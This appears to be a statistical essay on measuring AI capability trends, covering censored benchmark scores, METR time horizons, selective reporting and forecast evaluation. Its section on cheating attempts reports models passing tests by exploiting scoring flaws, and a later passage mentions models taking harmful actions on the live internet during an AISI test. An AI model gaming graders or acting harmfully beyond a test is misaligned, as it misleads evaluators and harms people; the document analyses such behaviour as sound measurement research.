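Statisticians call a result censored when they know only that it lies beyond some limit, as with a person who weighs more than a bathroom scale can show. Censoring is easy to overlook when the ceiling is below 100%. About 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, an older test of general knowledge, contain errors, according to Lee, so a model can hardly score above 93% without cheating. Frontier models since 2024 have all scored between 88% and 93%. With a formula whose maximum is 100%, a score of 93% gives a definite,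 moderate estimate of ability, however able the model is. The analyst should lower the formula's maximum to 93% or treat such scores as lower bounds on ability.

### The top of METR's suite

METR's suite came close to this situation in early 2026, with few tasks of 16 hours or more and none over 30. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that, of 19 software tasks METR thought would take people more than eight hours, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. The upper end of the model's interval, 66 hours, therefore depends on a few tasks. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing one task might have changed an estimate of about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20.

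METR's interval for Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model than Opus 4.6, was 8.5 to 55 hours. Its upper end is lower than that of Opus 4.6, and both upper ends exceed the length of the longest task in the suite. METR had no results on tasks that long, so both come from extending the logistic curve. Bootstrapping can't supply the missing information, and the fitted horizon rises sharply when a resample happens to leave out the tasks that a model failed.

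A model can exhaust a task suite at one success threshold but not at a higher one. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that Mythos Preview had exhausted the suite only at 50% success, and that plenty of room remained at 80% or 95%. He is right about 80%, since a chart in Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts the model's 80% horizon at 4 hours, well within the suite's range. But faulty tasks badly distort horizons at high thresholds. If 2% of the tasks at every length were impossible, no model could have a 99% horizon.

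The choice of tasks also matters more near the ceiling. When Barry left out METR's public tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 40%, which equals about three and a half months of progress at the rate since GPT-4. METR has published 34 of the 228 tasks: one of the 66 very short ones, 28 of the 157 in HCAST (its main collection of software tasks) and all five in RE-Bench. Anthropic said it had not trained on them, and Barry's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised the RE-Bench tasks, so the higher estimate may be legitimate.

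If a developer trained on public tasks, the estimated horizon would be too high, probably more so for recent models, and the trend would look too fast. Leaving tasks out because a model did suspiciously well on them creates the opposite bias. An evaluator should therefore decide which tasks count before seeing the results, or publish the figures with and without the disputed tasks. Removing public tasks doesn't prevent developers from training on similar ones. *How to game the METR plot* argues that a developer could collect machine-learning and cybersecurity prompts, fine-tune a model on them, and gain one or two extra successes where the suite has few tasks.

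### Using bounds in a trend

Suppose a company releases a model every quarter, and the models' true horizons are 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 hours. The doubling time is three months. If the suite can't measure beyond 16 hours and the analyst records the last horizon as 16, the fitted doubling time is 3.75 months. Progress looks too slow because the analyst treated a lower bound as a measurement. Dropping the last model would give the correct doubling time in this example, but with noisy results it also flattens the trend, because the analyst would drop models that noise pushed up to the ceiling and keep those that it pushed below.

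Censored regression uses the bound as it is. For the last model, the likelihood contains the probability that its horizon is above 16 hours:

Φ((log₂ of the horizon on the trend line − log₂ 16)/s)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and s is the scatter of releases around the line, in doublings. With s = 0.5, the probability is 0.02 for a line that predicts 8 hours, 0.5 for 16 hours, 0.98 for 32 hours and almost exactly 1 for 320 hours. The bound therefore counts heavily against slow trends and can't distinguish between fast ones.

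Censored regression needs a definite limit, but a test suite has no sharp limit, because a model with a 16-hour horizon fails half of the 16-hour tasks. Moss avoided choosing a limit by fitting abilities and the trend together from individual passes and fails. In such a fit, a model that passes every task contributes a likelihood that is flat at high abilities. On a chart, an arrow pointing up from that model's lower bound is more accurate than a dot.

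The human times contain censored results too. Suppose two people finish a task in 4 and 9 hours, and a third gives up after 16. METR's method excludes the third person and estimates the task's length as 6 hours, the geometric mean of 4 and 9. But if the third person would have needed at least 16 hours, the geometric mean of all three is at least 8.3 hours. This is why horizons rose when ErnestScribbler took failed attempts into account.

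### Longer tasks and their cost

The most direct remedy for a ceiling is to add harder tasks. In January 2026, METR increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, which narrowed the intervals for recent models, especially at the upper end. Suppose the evaluator in the five-task example adds five 128-hour tasks and the model passes two. The interval with a flat prior becomes 33 to 740 hours, and it barely changes if the prior stops at a working year instead of a working lifetime.

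Timing people on such tasks is expensive. METR pays people at least $50 an hour, so Lee puts the cost of one human attempt at a 160-hour task at $8,000 or more. Ten such tasks with three attempts each would cost at least $240,000, and many experienced programmers would have to leave their jobs for weeks to take part. An evaluator can avoid this cost by estimating how long the tasks would take people, which removes the ceiling but introduces error in the task lengths.

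METR extended its suite in November 2026, but the title of the report by Kinniment and colleagues still describes capabilities as "getting harder to measure". Task length is only part of the difficulty, and according to Newsroom America, the update includes tasks that require judgment and are relevant to automating AI research. In one, AI models designed new evaluations for METR's researchers to score, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

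These tasks leave models plenty of room to improve, but people have to score them, which takes longer than automatic scoring, and judges may disagree. A model can therefore be near the ceiling on automatically scored tasks while failing at others that matter just as much. An analyst should report the two kinds of task separately, because an average would depend mostly on how many of each the evaluator included.

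### Attempts in which the model cheats

Sometimes an AI model passes a test by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program instead of doing the task. In June 2026, METR gave three values for the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, one for each way of scoring its cheating.

The choice can greatly change the estimated horizon near the top of a suite. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at 16-hour tasks, passing four honestly, failing three and cheating on three. With a slope of 0.6, roughly that of Opus 4.6, these attempts alone imply the following horizons.

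| Scoring of the three attempts | Pass rate | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| As failures | 40% | 8 hours |
| Left out | 57% | 26 hours |
| As passes | 70% | 66 hours |

Leaving out the attempts in which the model cheated assumes that it would have passed them honestly as often as it passed the others. If it cheats mainly when it can't find an honest solution, the result is too high. Scoring these attempts as failures gives a lower bound on what the model could have done honestly, and scoring them as passes gives an upper bound. Unless the evaluator can fix the flaw and rerun the tasks, the result for this model is a range from 8 to 66 hours, before allowing for random error. If newer models cheat more often, the choice among these methods also changes the estimated growth rate.

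### Why a result is missing

An analyst can ignore some gaps in the data but not others. Let π(y) be the probability that a score of y gets published, and f(y | C) the probability that a model with capability C achieves it. A published score contributes

f(y | C) × π(y)

to the likelihood. An unpublished one contributes the sum of f(y | C) × (1 − π(y)) over every score it might have been. If π is the same for all scores, it doesn't affect the estimate of C. Statisticians describe such results as missing at random, a term that also covers gaps that depend only on information the analyst has and includes in the model, such as the release date. If low scores are less likely to appear, the results are missing not at random. The absence of a score is then evidence that it was low, and ignoring it makes C too high.

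Some of METR's results are missing because it lacked the capacity to evaluate a release, and these gaps probably have little to do with how the models would have scored. Other gaps are related to ability. When METR re-estimated only 14 of 33 models in January, one reason was that some of the others had been far from the frontier when they were released. Leaving those models out doesn't bias a trend in the best available models, because they would not have been on it. But an analyst who used the same 14 models to describe a typical release would overestimate its ability.

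### Developers' choice of benchmarks

Developers have a reason to publish their best results. Suppose a company runs ten benchmarks, and each one gives the model's capability with a random error of 2 ECI points. If the company publishes only the five highest results, their average is expected to be 1.5 points too high, which is about five weeks of progress at 14 points a year.

If selective reporting inflated every release's score by the same amount, the slope would not change. But if the company published its best eight results two years ago and its best five now, the estimated growth would be about 0.8 points too high. That error is small compared with the total growth of 28 points, but it could be a large part of the gap between two successive releases.

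Epoch AI acknowledges the problem and tries to reduce it by running some benchmarks itself and collecting scores from independent leaderboards. These scores appear whatever the outcome, so they should reduce the bias, but they can't remove it while developers' scores remain in the index. Epoch AI also requires at least four scores per model, which makes estimates more stable but protects only weakly against selective reporting, because a developer can publish four good scores as easily as one. Fitting the index with and without developers' scores would be a better check. If excluding those scores lowers recent models' index values much more than older models', selective reporting has made the estimated trend too fast.

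Epoch AI's rule of keeping a model's best score across its settings can cause a similar bias. A model with five settings has five chances at a lucky score, and recent models tend to have more settings than older ones. The best setting is still the right one to use if more reasoning really improves the results.

### Old benchmarks and new models

Evaluators rarely run old benchmarks on new models. Lee notes that AI companies have stopped reporting MMLU, presumably because scores no longer improve. These missing results cause little bias if the new models would have scored near the ceiling, since those scores would give little information about their ability. But if newer models have become worse at something that only the old benchmarks test, the missing results hide the decline and bias estimates upward. Running a few old benchmarks on new models would reveal such a decline. Epoch AI has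 added older benchmarks, with scores from developers' reports, to cover a wider range of difficulty. This strengthens the link between early and recent models, but it also adds more scores that developers chose to publish.

Selecting questions for a new benchmark can also bias a trend. If the makers keep only questions that today's models fail, some of those failures will be due to chance, so the scores will understate those models' ability. Later models weren't used to select the questions, so their improvement will look too large. The makers can avoid this by retesting today's models on the chosen questions and using only the new results.

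Benchmarks as a group favour tasks that a program can score, which Naam calls a selection bias. Naam compares benchmark forecasts with data from inside two AI companies, and estimates that AI models complete real research tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI with 80% success. The OpenAI figure is adjusted for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. The task lengths extrapolated from capability indexes were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively.

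Part of this gap exists because METR's human times are longer than an expert would need. Naam mentions estimates that an expert could be up to ten times as fast. If experts were ten times as fast, the gap would shrink to a factor of three or four. The internal data are also selected, since researchers decide which tasks to give an AI model. Still, the comparison is good evidence that a benchmark horizon should not be read as the length of ordinary research work a model can do. It is weaker evidence about whether the growth rate is wrong, although Epoch AI warns that the signs of acceleration it found are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check and developers have deliberately sought improvement.

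### Record-setters and unreleased models

Fitting a trend only to record-setting models, as METR does, favours models whose horizons are overestimated by chance. Suppose two equally able models come out together, and each horizon estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.93 doublings, which is about what the interval for Opus 4.6 implies. The higher estimate is then expected to be 0.52 doublings too high. Because both models attempt the same tasks, they share much of the error, and a correlation of 0.73 would reduce the excess to 0.27. With the same correlation, the excess would be only 0.09 for older models with an error of 0.3 doublings. This difference between newer and older models makes the fitted trend slightly too fast, and it grows as models approach the ceiling. An analyst can avoid this bias by choosing the frontier models on one set of tasks and estimating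 their horizons on another.

Public data also leave out models that companies use only internally. METR had access to some of these for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic reported in its documentation for Haiku 5.5 that its progress had sped up by a factor of 1.7. METR obtained 1.9, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, because it included newer models that Anthropic had not yet released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that the model Mythos was a single jump and the pace was otherwise unchanged.

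The increase from 1.7 to 1.9 is well within the interval. It could also be an artefact if the data include unreleased models only for the recent period, because only the end of the line would then be ahead of the public frontier. A fair comparison needs internal models from both periods, dated in the same way.

Outsiders can't check much of this. METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect information that could help other developers. The redactions may be justified, but readers have to rely on METR's interpretation of the redacted evidence, and METR considers that interpretation very uncertain.

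### Estimating the effect of missing scores

An analyst who suspects selective reporting can model it by specifying π(y), the probability that a score y is published, for example by assuming that developers are half as likely to publish a score below their previous model's. The published scores alone can't confirm that assumption, so it is better to try several and see which ones change the conclusion.

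Suppose a company published eight benchmark results for its old model, which together gave it 160 ECI points. For its new model it publishes five of the eight, and they average 166. With all eight weighted equally, the gain is 6 points if the three missing results would have averaged 166, and 4.5 points if they would have averaged 162. They would have to average 150, 16 points below the published results, for the gain to disappear. A reader who finds a shortfall that large implausible can accept that the new model is better while doubting the size of the improvement. An independent evaluator could narrow the range considerably by running one of the missing benchmarks.

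Simulation can measure the bias in the estimated trend if the synthetic data have the same kinds of gaps as the real data. Deleting scores at random, as in the robustness checks on BRIDGE and on the index by Ho and colleagues, can't detect bias from selective reporting. An analyst can instead simulate a full table of scores from a known trend, then turn scores at the ceiling into bounds, delete each developer's lowest results more often than its highest, remove new models' scores on old benchmarks, and select the record-setting models by their simulated horizons. Applying these rules one at a time, and then together, shows how much they raise or lower the estimated growth rate.

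## Deciding whether a trend has changed and testing forecasts

An analyst with complete and unselected results must still choose which curve to fit. AI models may have improved at a steady pace, sped up gradually, or jumped once and then returned to their earlier pace. These possibilities look much alike in two or three years of data but lead to very different forecasts.

### The candidate shapes

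In the formulas below, t is time in years and y is the measure of ability, such as the ECI or the logarithm of the time horizon. The other letters are constants to estimate.

| Shape | Formula | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | y = a + bt | The pace never changes |
| Line with a break | y = a + bt + c × max(0, t − t*) | The pace changes by c at date t* |
| Separate lines | y = a₁ + b₁t for non-reasoning models, y = a₂ + b₂t for reasoning models | Level and pace can both differ |
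| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | The pace changes by 2c every year |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p | The pace keeps rising if p is above 1 |
| Hyperbola | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | Ability becomes infinite at date t₀ |
| Saturating curve | y = a + L/(1 + e^(−k(t − m))) | Growth is fastest at date m, then levels off |

Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer. OpenAI released the first ones, o1-mini and o1-preview, in September 2024.

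For time horizons, y is a logarithm, so a straight line means exponential growth and an upward curve means the doubling time is shrinking. The two halves of a broken line must meet at t*, whereas separate lines also allow a jump. A forecaster needs to distinguish a jump from a steeper slope, because a jump adds to ability once while a steeper slope adds more every year.

A slight curve in past data can make a large difference to a forecast. For example, suppose that over a three-year record the horizon grows by 2.57 doublings a year, and a straight line puts it at 12 hours at the end. A quadratic with the same average level and pace, but a pace that rises from 1.67 to 3.47 doublings a year, stays within 0.45 doublings of the line throughout those three years. Two years later, the line gives a horizon of about 420 hours, or two and a half working months, while the quadratic gives 4,600 hours,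 or more than two working years.

### Fitting the past and predicting the next results

The straight line is a special case of the quadratic (with c = 0), so the quadratic always fits the past at least as well. A fair comparison has to penalise the extra parameter or test both curves on results they were not fitted to.

The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) applies a penalty. With n results, the analyst prefers the curve with the lowest value of

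n × ln(RSS/n) + k × ln(n)

where RSS is the sum of the squared errors and k is the number of parameters. A break adds two parameters, its date and the change of pace. With 15 releases, it has to reduce the squared errors by at least 30% to be worth including. The formula assumes independent errors, so if successive releases drift away from the trend together, it will accept too many breaks.

Expanding-window validation tests prediction directly:

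1. Fit each curve to the results up to an early date.
2. Predict the later results and record the errors.
3. Add the next result, refit and predict again.
4. Repeat to the end of the record, then compare the curves' average errors.

For example, suppose the horizons of six quarterly releases are 0, 1, 2, 3, 4.5 and 6 doublings above the first. A line and a quadratic fitted to the first four releases are identical, and both predict 4 and 5 for the last two. With the fifth release added, the line predicts 5.4 for the sixth and the quadratic predicts 5.9, so the quadratic is much closer. But if the fifth release had scored high by luck and the sixth had come in at 5, the quadratic would have been wrong by 0.9 and the line by only 0.4, so the comparison depends on a single release.

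This kind of test imitates forecasting fairly well, but only as far ahead as the test predicts. In the three-year example, the line and the quadratic differ by about one doubling six months after the record ends. The error in a single horizon estimate as uncertain as Claude Opus 4.6's has roughly that standard deviation, so the next release would rarely make clear which curve is right. By the time several releases have done so, the forecaster may need to predict the following two years, over which other curves diverge.

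### Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves

In April 2026, Epoch AI used expanding windows to test whether progress had sped up on four measures of capability: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a set of machine-learning tasks. The eight curves it used were the first six shapes in the table above, an exponential, and a line whose slope grows with the logarithm of time.

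Epoch AI prepared each dataset in four ways, because the choice of releases can affect the apparent pace of progress. The first kept only models that set a record on release. The second kept the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The third recorded the best available score on every day. The fourth drew straight lines between successive records to get daily values, which keeps a burst of small releases from looking like faster progress. The conclusions were broadly the same for all four.

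Before comparing the curves, Epoch AI chose the error over the next six months as its main criterion. To test how robust each winner was, it removed single observations (or, for daily data, blocks of 10%) and checked whether another curve did better. Any curve that beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials counted as one of the best.

On three of the four measures, Epoch AI found strong evidence that progress had sped up rather than following a single line from 2023 onwards. The best curve overall was the pair of separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, with reasoning models starting from a higher level and improving two to three times as fast. Several other upward-bending curves also did well on individual measures, so Epoch AI could not give a precise growth rate.

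WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted its results best. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, unlike the conditions in which developers have recently trained them. Its data also cover only about a year before reasoning models, which is too little to detect a modest change of pace.

The evidence for the other three measures is weaker than the number of test windows suggests. For the ECI, the first window ends in June 2024, so the study contains fewer than four six-month periods that don't overlap. One jump in late 2024 affects the errors in many windows. The winning curve also benefits from hindsight, because nobody in June 2024 could have drawn a separate line for reasoning models that did not yet exist. The study is therefore better evidence that progress sped up than that any of the curves is a good forecast.

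The size of the change depends on a few old models. In a later table, Epoch AI reports that the ECI frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. The initial jump, from the September 2024 version of Gemini 1.5 Pro to o1-mini, was about 4 points, or eight months of progress at 6 points a year. Non-reasoning models also seem to have sped up. Their best score rose from 126.2 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 127.6 in April 2024, about 1 point a year, and then to 137.6 in February 2025, about 11 points a year. However, GPT-4's interval runs from 120.8 to 130.1, and its June 2023 version scored only 121.9. If the trend starts from that version, the earlier pace is 7 points a year and most of the speed-up among non-reasoning models disappears.

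### Whether two measures can share an artefact

The ECI and METR's time horizon both bend in 2024, but they may not confirm each other independently, because the tests may have caused both bends. From 2024 onwards, people created many new benchmarks for mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, the skills that developers were training into reasoning models. If new benchmarks separate models more sharply and reward exactly those skills, the ECI will rise faster even if broader ability doesn't. At about the same time, the best models moved from the very short tasks in METR's suite to its longer software tasks, which could have bent the time horizon trend.

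In principle, the ECI formula can account for sharper benchmarks because it gives each benchmark its own slope. But it also assumes that every benchmark has the same S-shape and measures the same single ability. If either assumption fails differently for old and new benchmarks, the difference can appear in the fit as a change of pace. WeirdML V2 involves no change from old to new benchmarks and shows no acceleration, which is consistent with both this explanation and Epoch AI's.

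An apparent speed-up in time horizons may also be an artifact of how hard the tasks are. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks of 3 and 25 minutes are almost equally hard for AI models, so steadily improving models would pass through that range quickly. By Lee's figures, the frontier crossed it between GPT-4, at 4 minutes in March 2023, and o1, at 40 minutes in December 2024. If this were the whole explanation, growth should have slowed after o1, but it sped up. The horizon doubled every 6.3 months from GPT-4 to o1 and every 3.4 months from o1 to Claude Opus 4.6, or every 3.9 if the true horizon of Opus 4.6 was 8 hours instead of 12. The similar difficulty of 3- and 25-minute tasks may have distorted the timing of the speed-up, but it can't explain the fast growth since o1.

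A cleaner test would run old and new models on one fixed set of tasks covering the whole range of difficulty, so that the benchmark doesn't change near the suspected break. Until someone does that, the ECI and the time horizon should count as less than two independent pieces of evidence.

### Four shapes, one past and several futures

In the forum post *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, Jonas Moss compared four trend shapes within the item response model described earlier, scoring each on held-out prediction, as was done for the four-axis index. The scores differed by at most about 6 points, a small gap for a dataset with thousands of attempts. Moss then calculated when each trend would reach a 50% horizon of 125 years of human work, which forecasters at the AI Futures Project associate with fully automated programming.

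| Trend in ability | Mean date for 125-year tasks | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | July 2032 | June 2031 to October 2033 |
| Power law | June 2030 | December 2028 to January 2033 |
| Quadratic | December 2029 | July 2028 to March 2032 |
| Saturating | Almost never reached | |

The straight line and the quadratic give dates 31 months apart. This choice of shape affects the date more than the required reliability does. If models must pass 80% of randomly chosen tasks of that length, the date is 25 months later for the straight line and 12 months later for the quadratic.

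The scores are nearly equal partly because this test also removes only one result at a time. Leaving out all results from the newest models would have been closer to forecasting, but with so few releases it might not have distinguished between the trend shapes either.

A forecaster who considers only the straight line and the quadratic must decide how likely each one is, and METR's results do little to settle that. If the straight line is right, AI will almost certainly reach 125-year tasks after June 2031, and if the quadratic is right, it will probably reach them earlier. The forecaster's probability of reaching them by mid-2031 is therefore close to the probability they gave the quadratic. Averaging the two trends' dates gives roughly March 2031, which hides this dependence and is not a likely month under either trend.

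Older data can help narrow the choice of shape, but only if the process that produced it is still operating. Thomas Kwa pointed out that METR's results go back to GPT-2 in 2019, and guessed that a straight line or a power law with a slight upward bend would fit the whole period best. Moss refitted the four shapes to all the available models, and their scores were even closer than before, within about 3 points of each other. The older models introduced a visible kink that no single smooth curve followed well. A line with a break was the obvious fifth shape to try, but Moss didn't fit one because the programs took too long to run.

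### How the starting date changes the doubling time

METR reported three doubling times in its January 2026 table, each from a different starting date. The last column extrapolates each trend from Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon in February 2026 to a 40-hour working week.

| Models released since | Doubling time | Growth in a year | A working week reached in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold | January 2027 |
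| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold | September 2026 |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | July 2026 |

A long window gives a precise estimate of a pace that may be out of date. Shortening the window makes the estimate more current but noisier. With evenly spaced releases, halving the window halves the number of releases and makes the standard error of the slope 2.8 times as large. METR's original report had already suggested a faster pace from 2024, but *METR time horizons now 10x year* notes that only six data points supported it at the time.

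The starting date should come from something other than the plot, such as the release of the first reasoning models. An analyst who picks the date where the line seems to bend will tend to start the window at a model that was below the trend by chance, which makes later growth look faster. Publishing the estimate for every reasonable starting date, as METR did for three, shows readers how much the estimate depends on that choice.

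METR updated the trend in November 2026 with the longer tasks described earlier. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months (about 110 days), or growing about tenfold in a year. Between the earlier estimate of 89 days and this one, the tasks and models in the fit changed and METR corrected its penalty on slopes, so the difference does not show a slowdown.

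GPT-6 Astra's release in early September came four months before the date implied by the trend since 2019. The release date fits the 131-day doubling time best, but it doesn't clearly favour that figure over the 89-day one. An error of a factor of 1.5 in either horizon would move the predicted date by about two months, which is most of the gap between the two predictions.

### Slope ratios

A slope ratio expresses a change of pace as a single number:

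slope ratio = (slope after the breakpoint)/(slope before the breakpoint)

Anthropic used this measure in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. A ratio of 1 means the pace of progress did not change, and a ratio of 2 means it doubled. The ratio depends on where the analyst puts the breakpoint.

Anthropic calculates the ratio from AECI, its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, but the problem is easy to reproduce with Epoch AI's public scores. Twelve Anthropic models, from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, each set a company record. For each breakpoint in the table, one line is fitted to the models before it and another to those after it.

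| Breakpoint | Points a year before | Points a year after | Slope ratio | Slope ratio without Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 14.4 | 18.8 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| October 2025 | 13.2 | 18.5 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| January 2026 | 13.4 | 17.4 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| March 2026 | 14.0 | 36.8 | 2.6 | 1.1 |

The ratio of 2.6 comes from just three models released within eight weeks. Without Claude Fable 5, the same public data show little acceleration, and with a breakpoint in January 2026 they show a slowdown. A jump by one model near the end of the record can change the ratio greatly when few other models fall on the same side of the breakpoint.

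This is the weakness thezvi described in the public evidence, which is consistent with a single step at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. If there was only a step, the next models should improve at the old pace from a higher level, whereas a faster slope would take them further and further above the old line. The unreleased models in METR's assessment of Anthropic can help distinguish the two. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of them, whose training finished between July and October 2026. thezvi argues that these models rule out the single step.

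With these models included, METR obtained a ratio of 1.9 for the period since October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the range across METR's alternative analyses as 1.1 to 2.9. The lower end of that range is well below METR's 95% interval, which starts at 1.5, so the interval leaves out an important source of uncertainty, the analyst's own choices. METR is more cautious in its overall judgement and would not be surprised by a ratio near 1.3 or near 3.

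When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. The ratio depends as much on the earlier pace as on the recent results. Infobae reports that METR warned that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. In the October 2025 row above, an earlier pace of 15 points a year instead of 13.2 would lower the ratio from 1.4 to 1.2.

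A slope ratio also doesn't show why a trend steepened. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not responsible and guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. These conclusions rest partly on the redacted evidence. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who says the report "is missing too much".

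### Forecasts and what happened

The surest way to compare trend shapes is to publish forecasts and wait. A forecast that others can check names the task suite, the success rate, the date and a probability distribution, since a single number gives no way to tell bad luck from overconfidence. If the distribution is normal in doublings with standard deviation s, and the outcome is d doublings from its centre, a standard score (without its constant) is

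score = −ln(s) − d²/(2s²)

Higher scores are better. Two forecasters might both predict 20 hours, one with s = 0.5 and the other with s = 1.5. If the horizon turns out to be 40 hours, the confident forecaster scores −1.3 and the cautious one −0.6. If it turns out to be 20, they score 0.7 and −0.4. Over many forecasts, a smaller s raises the average score only if the predictions are accurate enough to justify it.

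The UK AI Security Institute's estimates for cybersecurity tasks show how quickly a trend estimate can go out of date. The institute first estimated that the length of task AI models could complete was doubling every 8 months, which implies 2.8-fold growth in a year. It later revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, which implies 5.9-fold growth. Newer models then exceeded even the faster trend. Their results are good evidence against the 8-month forecast but weaker evidence of a further acceleration, because one or two models above the line could reflect a one-time jump.

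METR's old trend also gave forecasts that were too low. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Ajeya Cotra recalls that the best measured horizon was about five hours at the start of 2026, and that growth at the 2019–2025 pace would have raised it to somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Within a month she considered her own forecasts for software engineering much too conservative. By November the reported horizon was about a working week, roughly double what the old pace implied.

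A single result could not have shown this at the time. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly above METR's trend at 50% success, but well within its uncertainty, and on the trend or slightly below it at 80%. The forecast misses since then are stronger evidence together, but they are not independent. The same few releases drive METR's horizons, the ECI and the cybersecurity results, so underestimating all three is closer to one mistake than three.

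*METR time horizons now 10x year* predicted that growth would probably return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) takes up a sizable share of computing budgets. METR's November doubling time of 3.6 months shows no slowdown yet, but the forecast period has another year left.

Forecasts of AI's effect on research are harder to score, because people may mean different things by a speed-up. thezvi reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. If AI assistance accounts for 80% of the acceleration METR measured, a ratio of 1.9 corresponds to a speed-up of about 1.7 from AI alone. The lower end of METR's interval would give 1.4, which is still above the forecast. The lowest of METR's alternative analyses, however, would fall below it. The forecast was probably too low, but the measurement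 is too uncertain to say by how much.

Data from real research work point to slower progress. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports how often its agents completed research tasks on their own:

| Human time for the task | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

We can turn these rates into rough horizons by taking the logarithmic midpoint of each range and drawing a logistic curve through the two points for each month. The 50% horizon rises from about 50 minutes to 2 hours 13 minutes, a doubling time of five months. The 80% horizon rises only from 13 to 16 minutes, because the October curve is flatter. This may explain why Naam finds that OpenAI's real-world horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October than the *AI 2027* scenario or extrapolations of METR's chart had predicted. Both 80%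 figures are far shorter than the shortest tasks in the table and depend heavily on the curve. The improvement on tasks of 2 to 8 hours is substantial and measured directly, though researchers may have changed which tasks they gave the agents.

Time horizons at 50% success grew at similar rates on METR's tasks and OpenAI's research tasks, with doubling times of 3.6 and 5 months, but the horizons differ by a factor of nearly 20. Anyone who uses METR's trend to forecast the automation of research also has to forecast that gap.

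Surveys of experts have also lagged behind progress. The Forecasting Research Institute, which collects predictions from specialists and from forecasters with strong records, concluded in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Its panel's median date for artificial general intelligence was 2050, using a demanding definition and assuming it arrives before 2100. Nobody can score that forecast yet, and the benchmark errors don't show how much to revise it, because that requires a separate assumption about how benchmark results relate to general ability. Questions that resolve within a year or two are more useful for testing which forecasting methods work.

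## Estimating trends in rare and harmful events

Governments and developers want capability trends mostly because they worry about harm. But an AI model's ability to cause harm, how often it behaves harmfully in tests, and how much harm occurs in the world are different quantities, so a trend in one does not imply the same trend in another.

Suppose people use a model a million times in a year, it behaves harmfully in 0.1% of uses, and 1% of those cases do damage. That makes 10 harmful events. A year later, people use its successor ten million times. It behaves harmfully in 0.05% of uses, and 2% of those cases do damage. The number of harmful events rises to 100, although a chart of the rate of harmful behaviour in tests would show a clear improvement.

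The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has data on all three quantities for cyberattacks. It measures capability on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for a model to attack. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, these networks are small and undefended, the attacker already has access to them, and the results don't show how well models would do against defended, real-world systems. In July 2026, AISI caught models taking harmful actions on the live internet during a test, but it found no evidence that they had caused real-world harm.

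### No failures in 100 runs

Suppose an evaluator runs a model 100 times and never sees the harmful behaviour. The true rate could still be 1%, because a model with that rate would show no harmful behaviour in 100 independent runs 37% of the time.

With a uniform prior, the posterior is Beta(1,101), and the probability that p is above some value u is (1 − u)^101. Setting this to 0.05 gives the 95% upper bound:

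u = 1 − 0.05^(1/101) = 2.9%

If the 100 runs are correlated and provide only as much information as 20 independent runs, the exponent becomes 1/21 and the bound rises to 13%. The evaluator can't estimate that correlation from these results, because 100 identical outcomes contain no variation and clustered standard errors would be zero. The evaluator has to judge the correlation from similar tests that did produce failures, or reduce it by varying the tasks and starting conditions.

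The estimate also depends heavily on the prior. With a Beta(a,b) prior and no failures in n runs, the posterior mean is a/(a + b + n), so halving a roughly halves the estimate even when n is large.

| Prior | Mean before the test | Mean after 100 runs without failure | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1,1), uniform | 50% | 0.98% | 2.9% |
| Beta(0.1,9.9) | 1% | 0.09% | 0.5% |

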